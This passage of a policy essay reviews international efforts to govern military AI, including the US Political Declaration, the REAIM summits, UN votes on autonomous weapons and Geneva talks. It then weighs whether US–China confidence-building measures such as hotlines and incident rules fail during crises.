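The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. It calls for careful testing and for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that countries joined that November left that out.

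The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6.

| Measure | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join | Did not join |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not take part |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | Did not take part |
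| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |

Support from the largest military powers has shrunk. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 REAIM summit signed its declaration. The United States launched its own declaration and rejected another within three years, so a rival has some reason to doubt that American promises will outlast a change of government. In late 2025 the United States and Russia also voted against a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, a year after Biden joined Xi in the Lima statement.

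Talks on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members gave a group of government experts until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a text, and Russia has long opposed new binding rules.

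These forums can still influence the many countries that buy or build military AI, and could make it easier to identify a third power whose systems cause trouble. They have much less effect on the rivalry between the United States and China, because a norm changes what a state expects of its rival only if the rival has reason to follow it. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI.

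### Do these measures fail when they are needed most?

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the US–China dialogue and incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. They have no verification or enforcement and would neither slow AI development nor alter the balance of power, but they could make inadvertent or accidental escalation less likely.

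This is a fair standard, and it answers the complaint that the measures don't stop the race. It fits what the two governments seem able to accept. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise recommends starting with regular exchanges between technical experts and setting red lines only after some trust has returned.

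The more serious objection is that confidence-building works in calm periods but fails in crises. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, 90 happen in calm periods and carry a 0.001% risk of war each, while ten happen in crises and carry a 0.1% risk each. The crises account for 92% of the total risk. A channel that works 90% of the time, and halves the risk when it works, would cut the total by 45%. If it worked 90% of the time in calm periods but only 20% in crises, it would cut the total by 13%.

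The cancelled maritime talks and the unanswered calls support the objection. Rules of behaviour did not prevent risky intercepts either. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 of them against American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

The American–Soviet record is better. Johnson's hotline message came during a war, and the navies largely kept to their rules in the Mediterranean in 1973. One difference may be that the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. Another is that Moscow mostly accepted that American ships would be nearby, whereas Beijing objects to American patrols near its coast.

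The objection also applies more to some measures than others. A hotline fails if one person refuses to answer, but a rule already programmed into a navy's boats keeps working unless somebody removes it. An officer who has attended the annual meetings will recognise an odd manoeuvre even if the next meeting never happens. A state that expects its channels to close in a crisis should therefore settle as much as it can beforehand, including how its boats will behave, how it will mark them and what an automatic notice will contain.

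Hotlines, incident rules and pledges of human control will not restrain a government that wants its rival to feel in danger. It can ignore hotline calls and order its boats closer. But it may still want to tell its rival that it did not intend a particular collision, and for that it needs a channel the rival has come to trust.
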